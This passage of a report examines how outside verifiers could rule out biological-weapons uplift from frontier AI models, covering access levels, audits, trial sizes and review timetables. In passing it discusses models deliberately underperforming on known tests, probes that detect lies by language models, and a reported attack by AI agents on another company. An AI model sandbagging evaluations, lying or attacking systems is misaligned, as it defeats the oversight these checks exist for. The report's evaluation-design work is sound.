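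Someone verifying a biological claim would find it harder to fill the gap with outside evidence. Many people would like to automate their research, and anyone who managed it would probably tell others, so months without such reports are evidence that the model can't do it. Few people try to make a biological weapon, those who do have strong reasons to hide it, and developers' filters block much of the help a model could otherwise give. A few months without reports of misuse after a release are therefore much weaker evidence about biology, so the developer's own evidence has to be better. METR did not review the two chapters on chemical and biological weapons in the same Risk Report, and said it lacked the expertise to judge how soon models might automate work in such fields.

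Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review. It did not use the veto or remove anything from the text, and METR hopes that developers will in future be able to remove only sensitive details. METR could tell people throughout that a review was under way, so they would have had reason for suspicion if it had never appeared. But a reviewer might still soften its wording to avoid a veto without readers being able to tell.

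### Agreement based on public evidence

The outside group that assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 worked only from public evidence. It agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic had based its conclusion mostly on exercises with a few people, in which models failed to provide good strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or technical advice with the right degree of confidence.

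The group's agreement depends on Anthropic having described those exercises accurately. METR could compare a published summary with details of employees' answers, but the assessors of Mythos 5.1 had no such records, so they could not check what the experts asked or how the experts marked the answers.

The assessors also suspected that one automated test, a biological design task, had understated what the model could do. People had at most two to three hours to work on it. The model could use tools for up to two hours and had access to a graphics processor and one million tokens. The assessors priced the tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At those prices, two to three hours of a scientist's time would cost 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, although including the cost of the processor would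 reduce the ratio.

Comparing the model's budget with an attacker's matters more than comparing it with the human participants'. The team described in CB-2 has millions of dollars, and $1 million would buy 20 billion tokens at that price, 20,000 times the model's allowance. The model did not seem to have reached the top of the test's scale, so a larger budget might have raised its score. The assessors asked Anthropic to increase the budget, show how the score changed as it grew, or explain why the existing limit was enough. They said they couldn't be certain, without more information, that the model had underperformed.

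A verifier with access to the company's files could answer only some of these questions. The files would show how many experts took part and whether their notes supported Anthropic's summary. If Anthropic had already tried a larger token budget, the files would also show the result. If it hadn't, the verifier would have to ask for a new test.

Anthropic had let outside organisations examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for other risks, such as its ability to act autonomously, but had not disclosed any outside assessment of chemical or biological risk. The assessors called this highly concerning. At a minimum, they wanted an outsider to see all the non-public data behind the decision, get answers to follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They said a SecureBio report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report described how this could work, and recommended similar assessments for major model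 releases.

The trust that oversees Anthropic had not requested such a review of the August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a generally favourable commentary on that report, thezvi (2026) urged the trust to request one next time.

### When doubt counted against the model

Anthropic's own claims about biological risk have changed several times, and not always because of new test results. The best-known change came in May 2025, when the company said it could no longer rule out dangerous help from Claude Opus 4.

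The announcement had practical consequences because of a rule Anthropic adopted in October 2024. The rule required the company to make an affirmative case that each model was sufficiently far from a dangerous threshold, rather than rely on a fixed list of tests. Anthropic could no longer make that case with confidence for Opus 4. Because the rule counted doubt against the model, the difficulty of ruling out a dangerous capability led to stronger safeguards.

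Anthropic did not put a number on "sufficiently far". Its original policy had required a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and the point of danger. The company replaced this with a more general requirement because it could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with its methods. An outsider could therefore confirm that Anthropic had argued that a model was safe, but could not check the result against a published distance.

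By the time Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it had moved from "cannot rule out" to a stronger conclusion about known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic considered CB-1, the threshold for those weapons, likely crossed. The model's advice was specific enough to save even experts substantial time. Anthropic still described the risk of a catastrophe from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", because it was relying on filters, access controls and security to prevent misuse. Novel weapons were the only area where it still claimed that its models lacked a dangerous ability, and the threshold for those was about to change.

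### How a new threshold can reverse a finding

Anthropic has described its higher biological threshold in at least three ways. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. A later version covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons. Since May 26, 2026, the threshold has required a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers, but concluded that they did not meet the new definition.

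One set of results can support opposite findings, depending on the wording used. Suppose that 5% of well-funded teams complete a safe proxy project without a specialist, 40% complete it with one, and 20% complete it with a model instead of a specialist. The model quadruples the success rate, which most people would call significant help. But it adds only 15 of the 35 percentage points that a specialist adds, so it is a poor substitute for one. A verifier could honestly report a rule-in under the "significantly help" wording and a rule-out under the "functionally substitute" wording.

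Some kinds of help may not count as substitution. If a model lets a team's existing specialist finish in half the time, the model has not replaced anyone, but the team is more dangerous. thezvi considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that one.

Anthropic writes in its changelog that it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a good case for this, because any model useful to biologists would probably help a well-funded weapons team in some way. A threshold based on significant help might therefore not separate a model that speeds up routine work from one that removes the main obstacle. The new wording is also more specific, which makes it easier for a verifier to test.

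A company can always stay below a threshold by rewriting it whenever its models come close. Anthropic redefined its threshold two days before it published the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.8. The timing doesn't show that the model's test results prompted the change, and the new definition may be better either way, but outsiders have only the company's brief explanation to judge by. thezvi accepts that developers sometimes have good reasons to relax their rules, but argues that they should need much stronger evidence when the change affects a decision they are about to make.

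thezvi also expects Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous if it is obviously risky but falls outside the exact wording. The expanded biological protections that the company later gave Opus 5.5, despite ruling out CB-2, fit that expectation. Even so, a promise that depends on the company's good sense is hard for an outsider to verify.

The change also affects how readers should compare attestations. If one verifier found in April that a model might cross the threshold, and another found in June that a stronger model did not, readers might conclude that the danger had fallen. A verifier could prevent this misreading by stating which version of the threshold it used and what it would have concluded from the same evidence under the previous version.

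### The risk rating that Anthropic corrected

A *risk* rating depends on safeguards as well as on what a model can do. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low. In its August 14 Risk Report, it raised the February rating to low because it had found a gap in its safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

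From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test Anthropic's models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging that would have drawn attention to dangerous conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that CB-1 describes.

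Anthropic then had to show that nobody had misused the gap. It had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people sent during the period. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 of the contractors' test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

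The search is reassuring but limited. If 30 transcripts chosen at random from the 378 contain no misuse, up to 34 of the 378 could still contain some, at 95% confidence. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a testing role would have been enough. An attacker in that role could have hidden harmful requests among legitimate tests, so staff had good reason to read all 378 transcripts. For the millions of exchanges the scan did not flag, the result depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous conversation. Anthropic could measure this by planting known examples, as the Finnish laboratory does with tapeworm eggs.

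Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It lowered its confidence anyway, because the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

A verifier who had read every document behind the February rating might therefore have endorsed it, because the documents could not have included a problem the company had not noticed. To find the problem, the verifier would have had to list every route by which people could reach the models and ask for proof that the filters were working on each one. Outsiders sometimes know about a route the company has missed. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models for other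 purposes. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without its biological filters.

For the August report, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for anything the draft had misrepresented, omitted or redacted unnecessarily. The model's review took 24 minutes and was largely favourable, but it criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. The model could search much more of the company's records than METR had seen, but it was Anthropic's own product. An independent verifier would need similar access to check whether the published conclusions left out anything important.

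## What access and time a verifier needs

A verifier with full access to a company's records can check what the company has found. To attest that a model gives no meaningful uplift, they also need to test the model themselves or watch people use it, which requires a suitable version of the model and enough time. Outside testers often lack both. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, had less than a week to evaluate it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and proposes three levels of access, each allowing at least 20 business days.

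### Access, information and time

With *black-box* access, evaluators can send a model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train it further on their own data. *White-box* access adds all of the model's internal calculations and full control over further training. Charnock and colleagues count access to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, as black-box access. A company can therefore share such a version, removing one of the most common causes of a misleading failure, while keeping the model's design secret.

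Evaluators also need information about the training data, the company's own tests, its safeguards and how it deploys the model. A company can disclose a lot or very little about each. For one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. If OpenAI's tests had missed the same things as METR's, that assurance would have been true but not very useful. Full transcripts of the internal tests would show whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because the testers set up the test badly.

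| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including a version without refusals and the option to turn filters off | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training | Also the methods behind internal tests and the settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
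| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

By this scale, the Sonnet 4.5 evaluators had too little time even for AL1. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious problems using existing tools, but can't design new tests, fix faulty ones or run them again. This limit weakens a rule-out more than a rule-in, because a model's failure on the third day might only mean that a tool wasn't working.

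Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for big jumps in capability, and AL3 when a decision about release depends on the result. A biological rule-out that determines a model's protections seems to need AL3, but in January 2026 the researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a company's private model. They add that a company can offer one level of access to the model and another level of information. For a rule-out, AL2 access to the model with AL3 access to the transcripts would make sense, because further training brings out much of what a model can do and the transcripts show how hard the company tried. White-box access would matter more if the verifier suspected the model of deliberately underperforming.

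### What existing standards require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It suggests that 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues infer most of the requirements for access and information from the code's appendices, and accept that others could read it differently. They think developers probably have to provide the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning. Where relevant, developers must also hand over training data, test sets and past results. Twenty business days is four weeks, half the time Active Site's novices spent in the laboratory, so a developer could comply with the code without giving evaluators enough time for a trial like that.

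The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations in a standard called AEF-1. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access for what they are assessing, which leaves them to decide how much is enough. SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published its rules for applying the standard. It asks developers for model versions without safety filters or safety training, and it reports how long it had and which versions it was given. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so and describes how that probably affects its judgment of the risk.

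SecureBio also keeps some questions to itself and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on questions that others have seen. This could help expose falsely reassuring results, because a model trained to do badly on a known biology test might do noticeably better on the secret questions.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits by how much confidence they deserve. The lowest grade, AAL-1, covers a review of a few weeks to a few months in which auditors test the model through an ordinary connection and mostly take the company's word for everything else. They list "capabilities requiring sophisticated elicitation" among the things such a review can't detect. Their example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that auditors found no evidence, in three weeks, that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, which doesn't rule out that it could.

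An AAL-2 audit takes months. Auditors get grey-box access, remove all the safeguards, repeat a sample of the company's tests and look for deliberate underperformance. They also interview staff and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. AAL-2 is the lowest grade that could plausibly support ruling out meaningful help from a leading model. AAL-3 involves years of continuous oversight, and AAL-4 is meant to detect a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

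Higher grades mainly give readers more reason to trust the company's account. An honest company with weak biology tests could pass a very strict audit, but the auditors would still have little basis for ruling out meaningful help with biological weapons.

### What a negative result should disclose

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, provide a checklist of 28 items for reporting chemical and biological tests, which they wrote after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profits. Readers can give a company's report one point for each item it satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. For a negative result, these are the most important disclosures:

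- the scores that would rule the capability in or out, and whether the testers chose them before running the test
- the exact version tested and, if it differs from the released version, an estimate of the gap in ability
- the safeguards that were active, the effort made to get around them and the number of refusals
- the prompts, tools, number of attempts and limits on computing
- the average and best scores, with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs
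- who the human comparison group were and how the testers recruited them
- what evidence would have overturned the conclusion
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the cut-off with an invented test on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer in their example announces beforehand that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, because the questions are much easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% would be only slight evidence that the model has the ability, and would lead to more testing. Readers can check the developer's conclusion against this rule, but they could not check one against the undisclosed thresholds that METR asked OpenAI about.

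If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can give it to an independent body instead and include that body's statement in its report. Readers should check whether the statement judges the test, as in "we read the prompts and consider them a strong attempt", or only confirms that the prompts exist, as in "we received the prompts".

The checklist covers how well a company reports its tests, so a bad test could get full marks if it were described completely. The checklist also applies only to benchmarks. An appendix gives some preliminary guidance on trials with people, but practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that certain details were often missing, and a verifier reporting a null result from such a trial would have to add them.

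### Whether more testing can replace access

Companies are more reluctant to give access than time or computing power, so it would help to know whether a verifier can substitute one for another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this on three auditing tasks. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied the probe's level of access to the audited model, the number of queries it could make and the probe's size. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. Higher levels added the scores or probabilities behind that output, and then the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output.

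In one task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps for this task. In another, the probe had to determine whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or substituted its response to something else. The last task was to detect lies in the responses of four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters.

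More queries and larger probes helped most in estimating the gap between groups. Access was decisive in detecting substituted responses, and the hidden layers nearest the input were the most useful. To detect lies, the probe needed access to one hidden layer, and access to more made little difference. On kinds of lies that were not in the training data, more access did not always help, but a larger probe did. Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes make up for less of one resource with more of another, and that the amount needed depends on the task.

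None of these tasks is much like ruling out biological uplift. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the probes' mistakes, but nobody has a large collection of language models known to give or not give meaningful uplift. The tasks also concern properties of a model's output, whereas uplift depends on what a person does with it. For the two detection tasks, the researchers measured how well a probe separated honest responses from dishonest ones across all possible cut-offs. A verifier attesting to safety has to choose one cut-off and mainly needs to know how many dangerous cases fall below it. "Compute" here meant a probe with at most 200,000 parameters, not the compute needed to retrain a leading model.

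The substitution task has the clearest lesson for verifiers, though it used tiny models. If a verifier suspects a company of misreporting its results, asking the model more questions may not make up for a lack of access.

Researchers could use the same method to study rule-outs by hiding harmless skills in password-locked models. They would give testing teams different amounts of time, access and expert help, and count how often each team found the skill. Verifiers could then estimate the sensitivity of testing at each level of resources, which they now have to guess.

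### Arrangements in late 2026

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to the broadcaster CNA. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The architecture is probably the least serious of these gaps when the aim is to rule out meaningful help with biological weapons. Customer data might matter more, because it could show whether anyone has already obtained dangerous help.

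Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of its February report, but under the new arrangement it can only require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the redacted information.

METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need that approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It had published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, and in October it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report.

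So the outside group with the deepest access declined to review the biological chapters of the February report, and SecureBio, which specialises in biology, has the least access. Anthropic has said that outside evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions, but SecureBio's tier does not provide that freedom. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models operate, and it says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Until SecureBio has those rights, any reassuring statement it publishes about Anthropic's models is one that Anthropic could have stopped.

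These terms followed a dispute. According to The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks said both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as late as October 5. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had earlier investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

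That investigation also shows how hard it is to set a time limit in advance. OpenAI and the investigators had planned two days at the company's offices, but the work took six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps, so stopping after two days would have left them with incomplete records. Goyal and colleagues note that the three investigators were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

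Reviewing a document can take months. Anthropic's August 14 Risk Report covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web. METR published its review of one section on October 20 and its review of the section on automated research on November 5, nearly 12 weeks after the report came out.

### What rule-ins and rule-outs need

The next table compares what a verifier needs in order to show that a model has a dangerous capability with what they need in order to rule out meaningful uplift for novices. Needs marked "specified" come from a published standard or proposal, and those marked "inferred" follow from the calculations and cases in earlier sections.

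| Requirement | To rule in a capability | To rule out meaningful uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Any version that people can use or soon will (inferred) | The released version, or another version with an estimate of the difference (specified) |
| Refusals and filters off | Unnecessary if the model answers anyway (inferred) | Yes (specified) |
| Further training | Unnecessary (inferred) | Yes if customers can train the model (specified) or attackers might get its weights (inferred) |
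| Raw transcripts | Those that record the success (inferred) | All transcripts of internal tests (specified), plus participants' notebooks from any trial (inferred) |
| Expert hours | Perhaps 10 to 50, to check the answer twice (inferred) | Perhaps 2,000 (inferred) |
| Participants | None (inferred) | About 75 to 300 in each group (inferred) |
| Weeks | One to three for obvious dangers (specified) | At least four for tests of the model (specified), and about 14 with a laboratory trial (inferred) |

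There is no standard for how many hours experts should spend. The figure of 2,000 comes from an example of good reporting that McCaslin and colleagues invented, in which six researchers work on elicitation for eight weeks, outside attackers contribute 120 hours, and biologists advise for 40 hours. If the researchers work 40 hours a week, the total is 2,080 hours.

The number of participants a trial needs depends on the baseline success rate and the size of the gain to be ruled out. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, as in Active Site's trial, about 75 people in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 10 percentage points when the model adds nothing. Under the stricter rules used earlier, ruling out a doubling of the success rate takes about 300 people in each group. A verifier who wants to show that uplift is *meaningful* also needs a trial.

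When ruling out CB-2, the verifier would have more reason to insist on further training and full transcripts, because a large trial is unlikely.

### A timetable for one rule-out

Suppose a developer asks a verifier to rule out a gain of 10 percentage points for novices. The verifier has already equipped a laboratory, recruited 153 people and registered the tasks, the margin and the analysis. The verification period starts when the developer hands over a fixed version of the model.

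| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Testers try to draw out the model's best performance |
| 1–8 | Participants work in the laboratory |
| 9–10 | Assessors mark coded samples, and statisticians run the registered analysis |
| 11–12 | Biologists read notebooks and transcripts to find out why people failed |
| 13–14 | The developer proposes redactions, and the verifier publishes |

The figure of four weeks for model testing comes from the EU code, and the figure of eight weeks in the laboratory comes from Active Site's trial. The estimates for the later stages are optimistic, since METR needed over seven weeks for one section of a Risk Report and the reanalysis of Active Site's notebooks appeared more than a year after the trial.

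A verifier who received Claude Mythos 5.1 on its release date, September 1, 2026, would have finished on December 8 under this timetable. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. If the developer wanted to rule out a doubling instead, the verifier would need 600 participants. A laboratory with room for 153 at a time would need four rounds, and the work would take about 38 weeks instead of 14.

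A developer could shorten the wait by giving the verifier an earlier version of the model while still training the final one. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in the 20 business days before release, so the verifier would have to repeat some tests on the final version and estimate the difference.

A verifier could also use one trial for several models. Suppose the trial rules out a 10-point gain for one model, and a later model scores no higher on reliable "correlates of uplift", the quick tests that SecureBio hopes to develop. The verifier could then extend the finding to the later model without another trial, provided they compared it with the model in the trial and not just with the previous release. Anthropic made roughly this kind of argument when it said that Opus 5.5 shared several weaknesses with Mythos 5.1.

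A developer can release the model before the attestation is complete, with the protections it would need if it were dangerous, and relax them if the verifier later rules the danger out. The 14 weeks then delay only the lighter restrictions. This won't work for a company that wants to publish a model's weights, because it can't withdraw them afterward.

### When an attestation expires

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and to withdraw the finding automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds. They warn that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

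A finding about a model no longer applies once the developer changes the model's weights, even if the model's name stays the same. Verifiers therefore need a way to confirm that customers are using the version the verifiers tested. Brundage and colleagues suggest taking a statistical "signature" of the tested model's answers and comparing it with one taken from the public version.

A finding can also stop applying when a model gets new tools, for example if a verifier tested it with web search and the developer later connected it to specialised biology software. Weakening the model's filters would affect a risk rating, but it would not affect a finding about capability if the testers had already turned the filters off.

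Better elicitation is harder to notice because it can happen without any action by the developer. For example, someone might publish a method that makes the same model much better at planning laboratory work. Attackers who stole the weights could train the model further, and an attestation that covered only prompts and tools would no longer apply. Cheaper laboratory services could also undermine the finding by removing an obstacle the verifier had counted on.

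Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly, new reviews after major events such as a release, and automatic monitoring of things that change quickly. For a biological rule-out, the verifier could keep a small set of private tests and rerun them whenever a promising new method appears. If the model still scored well below the cut-off, the finding could stand.

An attestation might include an expiry clause such as "This finding lapses on March 1, 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model's weights, connects the model to specialised biology software, or learns of a method that raises its score on our private tests above 30%." After that, the finding may still be true, but the verifier no longer vouches for it. To know whether the finding has lapsed early, the verifier would need the developer to report such changes, or continuing access to spot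 them.

### Developers' objections

Developers worry most about leaks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators with grey-box access could work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it gives to different words. An evaluator might also share ways around the filters or use an unrestricted model to do harm. People who work with several companies could accidentally carry ideas from one to another.

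Attackers can target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they did not reach any sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality that limit how many of its staff know the most sensitive facts, which reduces the risk but can't remove it.

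Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can do most of this work without taking a copy of the model. The company can keep the weights on its own servers, let evaluators train and test the model through a controlled connection, record what they do and close their accounts when the work ends. It can also require them to read the most sensitive documents in its offices. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under similar rules. More advanced methods, in which neither side can see the other's secrets, have so far worked only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

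The number of people who already had unfiltered access also weakens the objection. About 50,000 people could use the contractor platforms on which Anthropic's biological filters failed to run. Giving a few vetted biologists unfiltered access would have added very little to the risk of misuse, though the comparison isn't exact because the contractors did not see the company's internal documents.

Some precautions would make the evaluation worse. One proposal in the October talks was to have company employees observe evaluators as they worked. This might prevent theft, but staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and METR has asked for private interviews. Brundage and colleagues also want to stop companies from watching the tests, so that companies can't train later models to do well on them. Recording which files evaluators open would protect most secrets without revealing the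 evaluators' questions.

Cost is a more serious objection for trials than for reviews. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Active Site's trial cost about $12,000 per participant, so a trial with 600 people might cost around $7.5 million, though reusing the laboratory would save some of that. Companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations can afford these sums, but a small developer may not be able to. Staff time is also scarce, because the people who can answer a verifier's questions are often busy preparing the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle requests and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

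Demanding all of this for every model would be unreasonable. A minor update needs less work than a major release, and a model far below the danger level may need only easy tests. If a developer can't rule out danger in a stronger model, it can protect the model as if it were dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, though this hinders some legitimate work by biologists.
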